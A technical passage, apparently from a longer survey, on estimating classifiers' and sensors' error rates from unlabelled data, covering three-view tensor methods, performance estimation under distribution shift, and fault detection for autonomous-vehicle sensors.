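The conjecture cannot be true as stated, because the vote counts do not depend on which labels are correct. Suppose that 500 of the 4,000 ordinary emails in the table are really spam, disguised so well that the filters treat them exactly like ordinary mail. The counts stay the same, so the method still estimates that filter 1 catches 90 per cent of spam, when it actually catches 950 of 1,500 spam emails, or 63 per cent. Adding a fourth filter with the same weakness would not reveal the error, because all four trios of filters would give the same wrong estimates. The equations find whichever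 division of the items into two groups makes the errors independent, and that division need not be the one between spam and ordinary mail.

Parisi and colleagues consider a case that is easier to detect, a cartel of classifiers coordinated to push the combined answer away from the truth. The covariances then fit the sum of two sets of factors instead of a single set. Afshar and colleagues use a similar pattern to find groups of related predictors. Both approaches need some classifiers outside the group, so neither can detect the problem with the disguised spam, which fools every filter.

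### Three experiments

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues compared trios of classifiers on the spam and twonorm data described earlier and on a mushroom dataset. For each dataset, they trained four classifiers to be as independent as possible. The first two numeric columns below show the average error covariances on each label, which they call error correlations. The last two columns come from applying the three-classifier solution to their published vote counts.

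| Dataset | Error covariance, label 0 | Error covariance, label 1 | True prevalence | Prevalence from the four trios | Largest error in any accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twonorm (artificial) | 0.000 | −0.002 | 49% | 48–49% | 1 point |
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 0.012 | 0.017 | 48% | 43–50% | 10 points |
| Spambase (ordinary mail or spam) | 0.006 | 0.067 | 39% | 23–28% | 34 points |

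The method works well on twonorm, where the errors are almost exactly independent. On spambase, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues point out that it recovers the accuracies on ordinary mail much better than those on spam, where the shared errors are much larger. The following table shows how large the difference is:

| Spam filter | Ordinary mail: true accuracy | Estimates | Spam: true accuracy | Estimates |
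|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 87% | 81–86% | 73% | 92–98% |
| Support vector machine | 93% | 93–94% | 34% | 48–55% |
| Decision tree | 91% | 83–88% | 65% | 79–82% |
| Naive Bayes | 96% | 96% | 52% | 72–86% |

All 12 estimates for spam are too high, probably because all four filters missed 185 of the spam emails. The filters' votes on these emails look just like their votes on ordinary mail, so the method counts most of these emails as ordinary mail that the filters labelled correctly.

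Comparing trios gives only a weak warning of how large the errors in the estimates are. The three estimates for the decision tree on spam agree to within 3 points, yet all of them are at least 14 points too high. The trios' estimates of the prevalence also differ more on the mushroom data than on spambase, although the mushroom estimates are much more accurate.

Corrada-Emmanuel later reported error correlations of around 0.01 in about 4,000 evaluations and concluded that engineers can build nearly independent classifiers. Two identical classifiers that are right 60 per cent of the time would score 0.24 on the same measure. But the averages for the mushroom classifiers are also close to 0.01, and some of the estimates for them were 10 points off. This is partly because an average can hide a pair whose errors are strongly correlated. Two of the mushroom classifiers had an error covariance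 of about 0.066 on label 1, almost four times the average for that label.

Shared errors distort the estimates more when a classifier is close to chance. Corrada-Emmanuel showed that the effect of a small shared error between two classifiers is inversely proportional to the third classifier's accuracy on a label minus the rate at which it outputs that label. Filter 3 labels 70 per cent of ordinary mail correctly but outputs "ordinary" for 62 per cent of all emails, a difference of only 8 points. The difference for spam is 32 points, so errors that filters 1 and 2 share on ordinary mail do more damage than errors of the same size on spam.

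### What a few labels add

A few correct labels can settle questions that unlabelled data cannot. They rule out the mirror solution, since a filter that is right on 18 of 20 labelled emails is not 10 per cent accurate. They can also expose disguised spam. If we labelled about 70 randomly chosen emails in the modified example, we would find about 20 spam emails, and filter 1 would catch about 13 of them instead of the 18 that its estimated accuracy implies.

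*Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation, a method that combines both kinds of data. It uses the probabilities that classifiers assign to each class, which carry more information than the final labels. The method models the joint distribution of all the classifiers' scores within each class, so it need not assume conditional independence. It fits this model with the EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene used for patient records, but fixes the labelled items to their known classes. It can then estimate accuracy or any other measure that compares scores with correct labels.

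Shanmugam and colleagues tested it with 20, 50 or 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, on tasks that included predicting hospital admissions and detecting toxic comments. They repeated each test on 50 random splits of the data and checked the results against thousands of other labelled items. With 20 labels, the accuracy estimates were off by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the closest competing method. Averaged over tasks and measures, the error was 5.1 times smaller than with the labels alone.

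The method helps less as the number of labels grows. Its error in estimating accuracy was 5.6 times smaller than with labels alone when there were 20 labels, 3.0 times smaller with 50 and 1.6 times smaller with 100. The benefit was largest for calibration error, which measures how far a classifier's stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies. An engineer using labels alone would have needed 539 of them on average, instead of 20, to match the method's estimate. For classifiers built on language models, the improvement over labels alone was smaller, at 2.3 times.

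All these results assume that the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same distribution. A vehicle that combined last year's labelled images with today's unlabelled ones would violate that assumption when it most needed the estimate.

### Moments compared with likelihood

With three classifiers, the method of moments and maximum likelihood usually give the same answer. The eight vote counts have a known total, so only seven are independent, which matches the number of unknowns. If the moment solution contains no impossible values, it reproduces the counts exactly, and no other model can make them more probable.

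The methods differ when there are more classifiers. Ten classifiers can vote in 1,024 ways, but conditional independence leaves only 21 unknowns. A likelihood method uses all the voting patterns, while the moment equations use only averages over pairs and trios. The likelihood method can therefore be more accurate, but maximising the likelihood is harder than solving the moment equations. The EM algorithm of Dawid and Skene can settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, depending on where it starts. Parisi and colleagues found that starting it from their moment-based combination consistently gave better results than starting it from the majority vote.

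Jaffe and colleagues also combine the two approaches by trying many values of the prevalence, computing the accuracies that the covariances imply for each, and keeping the value that makes the full set of votes most probable. The search is easy because it covers only one unknown. In simulations with ten independent classifiers, this method was more accurate than using third moments. However, it requires all ten classifiers to be jointly independent within each class, while the third-moment method requires this only of every three.

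Platanios and colleagues found a much larger difference in the opposite direction. On the NELL data, maximum likelihood was off by 2.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for agreement rates. With only 50 examples per category, the errors were 20 and 0.8 points. They attribute this to the optimisation, which may have stopped at poor solutions. A more basic problem is that their likelihood model allows any pattern of shared errors, so many sets of error rates fit the votes equally well. Adding a preference for independent errors reduced the average error to 1.5 points on the full data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well maximum likelihood works when the model is identifiable.

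Jaffe and colleagues showed that, with more than two classes, the analyst can estimate the prevalence of each class and each classifier's accuracy on it by treating each class in turn as "this class or not". Even splitting the classes into two groups in every possible way does not generally reveal how often a classifier mistakes one class for another, such as a lorry for a bus. Estimating those rates requires third-order moments of the original labels or the full likelihood.

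### Rankings

*Universalizing Weak Supervision* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends the equations to outputs that are neither numbers nor labels. The researchers want to build training data from several unreliable sources, which requires knowing how much to trust each one. A ranking of films, for example, can be rewritten as a list of yes-or-no statements, one for each pair, such as "A ranks above B". Each source then acts as a two-label classifier for every pair, and the three-classifier equations apply to each statement separately. Shin and colleagues represent other outputs as points in space and use products of their coordinates, much as triple collocation does. Continuous losses can also be estimated from three independent views.

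The method for rankings needs the prevalence of each statement as an input, and its theoretical guarantee is weak. The guaranteed error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of items, so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of the usual four times. The method still did well on two real ranking tasks, where models trained on the combined output of as few as five sources did better than models trained on a smaller number of correct rankings. An adaptation of Snorkel, an established system for combining unreliable labels, did not reach that level even with 18 sources.

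## Estimating a model's loss on changed data from three independent views

The three-classifier equations also work for a single model if its input comes in three separate parts. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) used this idea to estimate how well a model does on unlabelled data that may be very different from its training data.

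Their method estimates the model's *loss*, which measures how wrong its output is on one item. The *log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. It is 0.1 for a probability of 90 per cent, 0.7 for 50 per cent and 4.6 for 1 per cent. Unlike an error rate, the log loss distinguishes confident mistakes from hesitant ones. Statisticians call the average loss over the new data the *risk*.

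### Three views of one item

The *three-view assumption* requires the input to split into three pieces, or *views*, that are independent once the correct class is fixed. It also requires the part of the loss that depends on the correct class to be a sum with one term for each view.

Suppose that three people each write the same digit on a form and a model reads all three. Once we know that the digit is a 7, one person's handwriting carries no information about another's, so the independence assumption is plausible. It fails if one person writes all three digits, because someone who crosses one 7 will probably cross the others. It would also fail for the vehicle in fog, because fog degrades the laser's signal and the cameras' images at the same time.

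The model's designer can arrange for the loss to be a sum. Let a separate neural network for each view output a score for every class. The model adds up the three scores for each class, raises e to the power of each total, and divides by the sum of the results to get probabilities. Then

log loss = A − (s1 + s2 + s3)

where s1, s2 and s3 are the scores that the three views gave the correct class, and A is the logarithm of the sum used in the division. A does not depend on which class is correct, so its average can be computed from unlabelled data. Only the average scores for the correct class are missing.

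A full probability model in the style of Dawid and Skene would be impractical here because scores can take infinitely many values. Steinhardt and Liang point out that the number of examples needed to estimate the scores' whole distribution grows exponentially with the number of classes. The method of moments instead requires estimating only a few averages.

### From average scores to the loss

Suppose that the model tells 1s from 7s, and that each of the three views has these average scores:

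| Correct digit | Share of forms | Average score for 1 | Average score for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 3 | 1 |
| 7 | 40% | 1 | 3 |

The algorithm has to recover this table without knowing any of the correct digits. It starts with each view's pair of scores, which Steinhardt and Liang call a loss vector. Over all the forms, the scores average 2.2 for 1 and 1.8 for 7. The algorithm also averages the products of scores from two views and from all three. Because the views are independent within each class, the average product within a class is the product of the averages. For example, the product of the three views' scores for 1 averages 0.6 × 3³ + 0.4 × 1³ = 16.6. There are eight such three-way averages:

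| | View 2 score for 1, view 3 score for 1 | View 2 score for 7, view 3 score for 1 | View 2 score for 1, view 3 score for 7 | View 2 score for 7, view 3 score for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 score for 1 | 16.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
| View 1 score for 7 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.4 |

A table with three or more dimensions, such as this 2 × 2 × 2 one, is called a *tensor*. *Tensor decomposition* writes it as a sum of simpler tables, here one for each class. Each entry in a simpler table is the product of three numbers, one from each view.

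With two classes, we can do this by subtracting a multiple t of the right half of the table (the last two columns) from the left half. When the digit is 1, view 3's average scores are 3 and 1, so this class contributes three times as much to the left half as to the right. Setting t to 3 therefore removes it completely and leaves

−3.2, −9.6

−9.6, −28.8

The second row is three times the first, so the remaining class has average scores in the ratio 1 to 3. We don't need to know t in advance, because the two rows are proportional only when 3t² − 10t + 3 = 0, which gives t = 3 or t = 1/3. Using t = 1/3 removes the other class and leaves rows in the ratio 3 to 1. The ordinary averages and the two-way products then determine the sizes of the scores and the class shares, which are 60 and 40 per cent.

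The decomposition does not determine which group of forms contains the 1s, so the algorithm names the groups in the way that gives the lowest loss. With the right names, the correct digit gets an average score of 3 from each view, or 9 in total. If A averages 9.3, the loss is 9.3 − 9 = 0.3. With the names swapped, the total is 3 and the loss is 9.3 − 3 = 6.3. Ten classes can be named in about 3.6 million ways, but a standard matching algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

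Two views would not be enough. Their averages and two-way products would also fit a 90 to 10 split between the classes, with average scores of about 2.5 and 1.5 for the larger class and −0.7 and 4.7 for the smaller. This alternative fit would raise the estimated loss by about 0.25 per view. The method also works with more than three views, because they can be merged into three groups. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) does this with sets of imperfect labels, and uses a theorem from 1977 to show when the decomposition is unique.

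### Relabelled classes and hidden subclasses

Suppose that after training, everyone swaps the names of the digits 1 and 7. The images and all the averages stay the same, so the method still estimates a loss of 0.3, although the true loss is now 6.3. As with the spam filters' mirror solution, no method can detect the change from unlabelled data. Steinhardt and Liang call their estimate the *optimistic risk* for this reason. It equals the true risk as long as the model's scores still match the correct classes on average.

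The views can also be dependent given the digit if a class has subclasses, such as 4s written with an open or a closed top. Steinhardt and Liang show that the method still works if the views are independent within each subclass. The algorithm then treats open and closed 4s as separate classes, but each view needs extra outputs that help tell them apart.

### How much data the method needs

The number of examples that guarantees an accurate estimate depends on six quantities:

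- The permitted error, ε. Halving it takes four times as many examples.
- The permitted chance of failure, δ. Reducing it from 5 to 0.5 per cent takes about 1.6 times as many.
- The number of classes, k, since each class adds unknown averages.
- The share of the rarest class. If it is 1 per cent, 10,000 examples include only about 100 from that class.
- The average size of the squared scores, τ. Larger scores make the loss vary more from item to item.
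- The smallest singular value of any view's table of average scores, λ, which measures how well the views separate the classes. It is 2 in the example. If a view has the same average scores for both classes, λ is zero and no amount of data is enough.

The bound includes neither the number of input features nor any measure of how much the data have changed since training. But it is a polynomial with unspecified powers, so an engineer cannot use it to choose a sample size. The conditions in the proof include the tenth power of the number of classes, whereas Steinhardt and Liang found roughly cubic growth in practice.

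### The modified-digits experiment

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They built each image from three random MNIST images of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They trained a model on 10,000 of these combined images and estimated its loss on 10,000 test images. They dimmed each pixel in the test images by an amount that depended on its distance from the centre, and varied the strength of the dimming from 0 to 10.

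They compared their estimates with two simpler ones. The *validation error*, the model's loss on held-out images without dimming, is the same at every dimming strength, so it cannot show any harm from dimming. *Predictive entropy* is the average log loss the model would have if its own probabilities were correct, so it is too low when the model is overconfident. The three-view method estimated the true loss accurately. It did slightly better when the algorithm refined the decomposition by reducing the remaining mismatch between the observed averages and those the solution implied.

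The images were made to fit the three-view assumption, and dimming them did not violate it because each pixel changed by a fixed rule. In an ordinary digit image, the slant and thickness of the strokes would link all three sets of pixels. The experiment shows that the algorithm works with 10,000 examples when the assumption holds, but it isn't evidence that the assumption holds for real images.

We can also use the same averages to retrain the model without new labels, by adjusting it to minimise the estimated loss. When the dimming was weak, retraining made the model worse, probably because of sampling noise. When it was strong, the retrained model did about as well as one trained on dimmed images. Retraining typically needs more data than estimating the loss, by a factor of roughly the number of adjustable parameters.

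### The idea in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Steinhardt co-wrote, discusses this approach as one answer to changed data. In its example of the problem, a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones but is often highly confident in its mistakes.

Engineers often assume *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs have changed but each input still has the same probability of belonging to each class. They can then give more weight to the labelled training examples that resemble the new data. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* objects that this assumption is untestable, so a system that relies on it could fail silently. The weighting also becomes unreliable when the old and new data differ a lot.

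Estimating the loss directly can work even when accurate predictions are impossible, because the estimate then only has to be large. A large estimate could be reason enough for a vehicle to slow down, although a large loss alone does not show whether the model or the road has changed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* leaves open whether methods with such limited assumptions can handle complex tasks.

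### Estimators based on confidence or disagreement

Most current methods do not require separate views. Confidence-based methods use the probabilities the model gives its own answers. For example, *average thresholded confidence* chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled items above it equals the model's accuracy on those items. It then estimates accuracy on the new data as the share of new items above that threshold.

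*Disagreement discrepancy* is more cautious. It trains a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on the old data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. If even the critic cannot disagree much, the first model's error cannot have risen much, provided that the true labels are no less favourable to the model than the critic's answers. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, made this method less pessimistic by discounting disagreement on new items that resemble the old ones. They compared the methods on ten image datasets and one of online comments:

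| Method | Average error of the accuracy estimate | Estimates that did not exceed the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 points | 16% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 points | 29% |
| Disagreement discrepancy | 15.3 points | 99% |
| ODD | 11.9 points | 93% |

These figures leave out models trained to make old and new data look alike, for which both disagreement methods were less reliable. The best confidence-based method had the smallest average error but overestimated accuracy 71 per cent of the time. The cautious methods are better for deciding whether a system is safe to use.

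Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, tested how closely 12 measures of a model's outputs followed the model's accuracy. Average confidence explained 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy overall, but only 54 per cent for one model on corrupted photographs. The best measure, the nuclear norm, explained 98 per cent overall and 97 per cent in that case. It is high when predictions are confident and spread evenly across the classes, so it became less reliable when some classes were much rarer than others. A model that systematically swapped classes would have the same nuclear norm as a correct one.

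Rare classes are also a problem for confidence-based methods. In a test on heart scans in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), rescaling the model's confidence the same way for every class left an average error of 9.8 points, while rescaling it separately for each class reduced the error to 4.4.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that existing methods are weak because all their evidence comes from the model under test. It adds evidence from a large general-purpose model, which helps only if the two models don't make the same mistakes. Neither Mishra and Liu nor Deng and colleagues included the three-view method in their comparisons, so it is unclear how well the method would work on their data. It has the advantage of not requiring confidence to remain a good guide to accuracy, but few of these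 datasets have three independent views.

### When the views are partly dependent

Steinhardt and Liang left open whether the loss can still be estimated when the views are partly dependent, and how many views that would take.

*Causal Inference Despite Limited Global Confounding via Mixture Models* (Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues, 2021) gives a partial answer for yes-or-no signals whose possible links are known. Suppose the signals form a chain in which each depends directly only on its neighbours. Among items with the same value for signal 2, signals 1 and 3 are independent within each class. The algorithm holds some signals fixed in this way to obtain enough independent ones to separate the classes.

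Allowing dependence between signals requires many more of them. With two classes, three are enough if all are independent, and a chain needs six. For other patterns of dependence, 48 signals are enough for the algorithm if each has at most one direct link, and 243 if each has at most two, though fewer might also work.

Later papers relax the requirement to know the links. *Causal Discovery in Mixtures of Populations* (2023) studies how to learn the links when the class is hidden, assuming the number of classes is known and nothing else is hidden. *CARE* (2026) treats an influence shared by all the views as a second hidden variable. With two classes and two states of the influence, there are four groups to separate.

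*Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (2021) notes that if the engineer doesn't know about some dependencies between views, they cause an error that affects only estimates from unlabelled data. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that only a range of possible values can be determined without any independence assumption, and uses outside measurements of accuracy to narrow that range.

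### When there are only two views

The other open question was whether two independent views give an upper bound on the loss. They do for error rates, under a mild condition. Suppose two classifiers use separate views and, for every class, the first outputs the correct label more often than any other. Within each class, the second classifier would then agree with the first most often by always giving the correct label, and even then they would agree only as often as the first is right. The first classifier's error rate is therefore at most the rate at which the two disagree.

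The bound can be loose. Two spam filters that are 90 and 80 per cent accurate on both classes disagree on 26 per cent of emails, so the bound on the first filter's error rate is 26 per cent, although its true error rate is 10 per cent. If we also know the second filter's accuracy, we can calculate the first filter's error rate exactly from the earlier equation for agreement rates. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) traces this kind of relation to work by Blum and Mitchell in 1998. The argument gives no upper bound on the log loss, because a single confident mistake can make the log loss arbitrarily large.

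Even if the two classifiers may share errors, a known error rate for one gives a range for the other's. For example, if a reference test is wrong on 5 per cent of patients and a new test disagrees with it on 12 per cent, the new test is wrong on between 7 and 17 per cent. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the narrowest possible ranges for a test's accuracy on sick and healthy patients separately.

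A second dataset can replace the third view. Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori (2026), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence*, use two unlabelled datasets with different shares of each class. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of patients at the first hospital and 30 per cent at the second have a disease. Multiplying the first hospital's distribution of results by 1.5 and subtracting half of the second's cancels out the sick patients and leaves the distribution for healthy ones. The analyst doesn't know these multipliers, but can search for the ones that make the two views uncorrelated, then use them to calculate the share of sick patients at each hospital.

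Like the earlier hospital calculation, the method assumes that each group of patients looks alike at both hospitals. It also needs the shares to differ clearly, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the amount of data required. Hirose and colleagues also developed tests that use the same unlabelled data to check whether the two views are independent within each class.

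## Telling a predictor's failure from a change in the environment

A vehicle's computer can repeat the error estimates every few seconds and track which ones change. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues propose this as an early warning of failing sensors. They reason that errors in a well-engineered machine are mostly uncorrelated during normal operation, so a departure from that pattern is a sign of a problem. Which measurements have changed helps show whether the problem is in the machine or its surroundings.

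### What each event does to the measurements

In normal driving, the true gaps have a variance of 100 square metres, and the laser, cameras and network have independent errors with variances of 1, 4 and 9. The table compares normal driving with four events. In the first, the cameras fail and their error variance rises from 4 to 16. In the second, the traffic becomes more varied and the variance of the true gaps rises to 125. In the third, heavy rain doubles every error variance. In the fourth, fog adds the same error, with a variance of 25, to all three outputs.

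| Event | Output variances | D12, D13, D23 | Estimated error variances | True error variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 101, 104, 109 | 5, 10, 13 | 1, 4, 9 | 1, 4, 9 |
| Cameras fail | 101, 116, 109 | 17, 10, 25 | 1, 16, 9 | 1, 16, 9 |
| Traffic varies more | 126, 129, 134 | 5, 10, 13 | 1, 4, 9 | 1, 4, 9 |
| Harder conditions for all | 102, 108, 118 | 10, 20, 26 | 2, 8, 18 | 2, 8, 18 |
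| Common error | 126, 129, 134 | 5, 10, 13 | 1, 4, 9 | 26, 29, 34 |

The difference method handles camera failure, a change in traffic, and harder conditions well. When the cameras fail, D13 stays at 10 because it does not involve them, and the estimates correctly attribute the failure to them. When the traffic changes, the estimates do not change, because the truth cancels from the differences. Harder conditions raise all three differences.

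It cannot tell more varied traffic from a shared error, because their rows match in every measurable column. More varied traffic is harmless, while the shared error makes the laser's error variance 26 times larger. If the gaps and the errors are Gaussian, no other average of the three outputs on the same item can tell the two events apart either.

Output variances also take longer to measure than differences. Detecting a rise in output variance from 101 to 126 at three standard errors takes about 300 independent gaps. If a new gap is independent of the last one after five seconds, collecting that many takes about 25 minutes of driving.

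An error shared by only two predictors is easier to detect. Suppose that the laser and the cameras acquire a shared error with a variance of 12. The variances of the pairwise differences become 5, 22 and 25, the same values as if the network's error variance had risen from 9 to 21. The output variances distinguish the two cases, because the network's is 20 above the laser's if the network has failed and 4 below it if the other two share an error. The variance of the traffic cancels from this comparison, and about 150 independent items are enough to make it. The comparison assumes that all the predictors have the right scale.

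### A scale error that looks like a failure

When the cameras read 10 per cent low, as noted earlier, a wider spread of gaps raises the difference method's estimate for them. The table compares this with a real failure:

| Situation | D12, D13, D23 | Cameras, difference method | Cameras, triple collocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap variance 100 | 6, 10, 14 | 5 | 4 |
| Gap variance 400 | 9, 10, 17 | 8 | 4 |
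| Gap variance 100, cameras noisier | 9, 10, 17 | 8 | 7 |

In the second row, the vehicle has left a queue for open road, and the cameras have no new faults. In the third row, the cameras' random error variance has risen from 4 to 7. The differences are the same in both rows, so the difference method gives 8 for each, and only triple collocation distinguishes the two situations.

The covariance between y1 − y2 and y3 shows whether this problem is present. It is zero if the laser and the cameras have the same scale and the errors are independent. Here it is 10 when the gaps have a variance of 100 and 40 when they have a variance of 400.

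Triple collocation works poorly in short windows because the gap may hardly change. A practical compromise is to estimate the scales over a long and varied drive, use them to correct the outputs, and then apply the difference method in short windows. The vehicle must still re-estimate the scales from time to time, since a change of scale is itself a fault.

### A monitoring procedure

These results suggest the following procedure:

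1. While the sensors are known to be healthy, record their error variances, relative biases and scales as reference values.
2. In a moving window of recent readings, compute the average differences between outputs, the error variances and the output variances.
3. Compute the standard error of each estimate from the current error variances.
4. With four or more predictors, run the consistency check for correlated errors.
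5. Compare the results with the reference values and apply a decision rule.

| Change from the reference | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One error variance rises | That predictor is failing, or conditions affect it alone | Reduce its weight and test it |
| One predictor's average output shifts relative to the others | New bias | Check against a known distance |
| All error variances rise | Harder conditions | Slow down |
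| Output variances all rise by the same amount, differences do not | More varied world or common error | Seek outside evidence |
| Consistency check fails | Correlated errors or wrong scales | Stop relying on the individual estimates |

The reference values should stay fixed. If the computer kept replacing them with recent estimates, a slowly deteriorating sensor would never look different from its recent past.

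The third step prevents a failing sensor from setting off the alarm for a working one. With 100 items, the estimate of the laser's error variance normally has a standard error of 0.71, so an alarm set three standard errors above the true value of 1 goes off at 3.1. If the cameras' error variance rises to 16, the standard error of the laser's estimate rises to 1.3, and the laser's estimate gives a false alarm about 5 per cent of the time.

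A sudden bias can briefly look like noise. If the cameras' readings jump by 2 metres, D12 and D23 rise by 1 when half the readings in the window are shifted, then return to normal once all of them are. But the average differences remain shifted by 2 metres.

### Fast detection and false alarms

Suppose the vehicle collects ten independent items a second and uses a window of 100. The cameras' estimate has a mean of 4 and a standard error of 0.9. The next table shows how the alarm threshold affects false alarms and the time needed to detect a failure that raises the error variance to 16. Detection time is how long the average estimate takes to reach the threshold as the window fills with bad readings.

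| Threshold | Alarm level | False alarms per hour | Time to detect the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 5.8 | 10 | 1.5 seconds |
| 3 standard errors | 6.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 seconds |
| 4 standard errors | 7.6 | 0.07 | 3.0 seconds |
| 5 standard errors | 8.5 | 0.003 | 3.8 seconds |

Raising the threshold from two to five standard errors delays detection by little more than two seconds and cuts false alarms by a factor of about 3,000. The false alarm figures are based on 360 separate windows an hour. Checking the window after every reading would produce several times as many false alarms at the lower thresholds and over ten times as many at the highest. The figures also allow for the estimate's skewed distribution. At four standard errors, the actual rate is one false alarm every 13 hours, compared with one every 88 hours if the distribution were a bell curve.

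The length of the window matters more for small failures. With the alarm set at three standard errors, a window of 100 items would usually miss a rise in the cameras' error variance from 4 to 6, because even the new average is below the alarm level. A window of 400 would detect that rise after about 27 seconds, but would take 4.5 seconds to detect the large failure. A vehicle can run both windows at once. The laser's error variance is the hardest to estimate and also the slowest to check. With 100 items and the same threshold, a fourfold rise in it takes about 7 seconds to detect.

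Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019), in *Automatic Real-time Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles*, measured this trade-off on a real aircraft with a 2-metre wingspan. In 17 of 22 flights, they made the engine, rudder, elevator or ailerons fail in the air. Their software learned during each flight how the measured roll and pitch followed the autopilot's commands, and raised an alarm when a prediction was wrong by more than 4.5 standard deviations. Detection took 2.0 seconds on average and 5.6 at most. The software missed two failures and raised two false alarms in 29 minutes of flying, far too many false alarms for routine use. Keipour and colleagues warn that the method may miss gradual faults. A likely reason is that the software keeps updating its model and so adapts to slow deterioration.

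### Prevalence and error rates in classifiers

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues distinguish the prevalence, an environmental variable that describes the world, from the classifiers' accuracies, which are internal variables that describe the system. A spam filter may flag more email because there is more spam or because it has started to make more mistakes, and its output alone is not enough to tell which. Three conditionally independent filters supply enough equations to solve for the prevalence and the accuracies together.

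In the earlier example, 20 per cent of emails are spam and the filters are 90, 80 and 70 per cent accurate on both kinds of mail. The table compares a doubling of spam with a failure of filter 1:

| Event | Share flagged by each filter | C12, C13, C23 | Prevalence found | Accuracies found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 26%, 32%, 38% | 0.307, 0.205, 0.154 | 20% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
| Spam doubles | 42%, 44%, 46% | 0.461, 0.307, 0.230 | 40% | 90%, 80%, 70% |
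| Filter 1 fails | 38%, 32%, 38% | 0.154, 0.102, 0.154 | 20% | 70%, 80%, 70% |

Filter 1 flags many more emails whether spam doubles or filter 1 fails. When spam doubles, all three covariances rise by half. When filter 1 fails, C23 stays the same because it does not involve filter 1, just as D13 does not involve the cameras.

The mirror solution returns if a filter does worse than chance. The votes then fit two explanations: either that filter's accuracy is below 50 per cent, or the accuracy of all the others is. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues choose the first, which is sensible when filters break one at a time but wrong if a new kind of email makes most of them fail at once.

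The equations also miss cases where a change in the environment causes a predictor to fail. If the disguised spam described earlier starts to arrive, prevalence rises and the filters get worse at catching spam, but the solution shows neither change.

### Redundant sensors and consistency checks

Engineers have long used redundant sensors to find faults, often by comparing physical quantities that should agree. Verma and Bernstein (2023), in *Real-Time Kinematics-Based Sensor-Fault Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare sensors that measure different things. Exact laws of motion link position, velocity, acceleration and rotation, so differentiating a radar's position readings twice gives an acceleration to compare with the accelerometer's. The method identifies a single faulty sensor using six such comparisons in a ground vehicle and nine in an aircraft. They tested it on simulated data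 and on real data from a ground vehicle and an aircraft.

This kind of check is less sensitive to the environment than a learned model, because the laws of motion are the same in fog and in sunshine. But if two or more sensors fail together, the method can detect that something is wrong without identifying which sensors failed. Similarly, in one example from *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), consistency tests between software modules can identify what failed only if there is a single fault. The difference method can identify several faults at once if errors are independent, because it estimates each variance separately. When errors are shared, it can point to the wrong source, as it did when the errors shared by the laser and cameras made the network look faulty.

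*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes finding an unreliable output from finding the faulty module that produced it. Finding the output is more useful on the road, where the vehicle has to avoid an accident, while finding the module is more useful to designers and regulators. Error variances directly help to find unreliable outputs. If they show that the cameras are currently wrong by 4 metres instead of 2, the vehicle can give the cameras less weight even while the cause is unknown.

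Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* that methods for combining sensors can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. To help researchers test diagnostic methods, they released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded camera, laser and radar data, at four levels of severity, and labels every affected frame. They demonstrated it on recordings from the Boreas driving dataset but did not use it to compare diagnostic methods.

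### Separating sensor noise from the world over time

Averaging over separate items discards the information in the order of the readings. A real change in the gap persists into the next reading, but a random sensor error usually does not.

Suppose the true gap changes by a random step with variance 1 between readings, and the cameras' errors have variance 4 and are independent from one reading to the next. Each change in the cameras' output is the step plus the new error minus the old error, so its variance is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Two successive changes share one error, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −4.

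| Event | Variance of changes | Covariance of successive changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 | −4 |
| Cameras' error variance rises to 16 | 33 | −16 |
| Variance of the gap's steps rises to 25 | 33 | −4 |

The output becomes equally jumpy in both events, but the covariance shows whether the camera or the traffic is responsible, without a second predictor. *Unobservable Systems* (Kost, Duník and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method of this kind, which combines successive measurements so that the unknown state cancels and only the two kinds of noise remain. It works even for groups of atomic clocks, where only the differences between clocks can be measured.

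This approach requires a known model of how the world moves. Any sensor error that lasts for many readings, such as one caused by a bank of fog, also looks like real movement.

In *A recursive subspace based method for errors-in-variables model identification*, Das and Narasimhan (2026) try to avoid the first problem by estimating the model and the sensor noise together. They simulated two events and averaged the results of 50 runs for each. In the first event, the noise of four sensors gradually rose by 41 per cent while the process they measured stayed the same. Three of the final noise estimates were within 7 per cent of the true values, but the fourth was 85 per cent too high.

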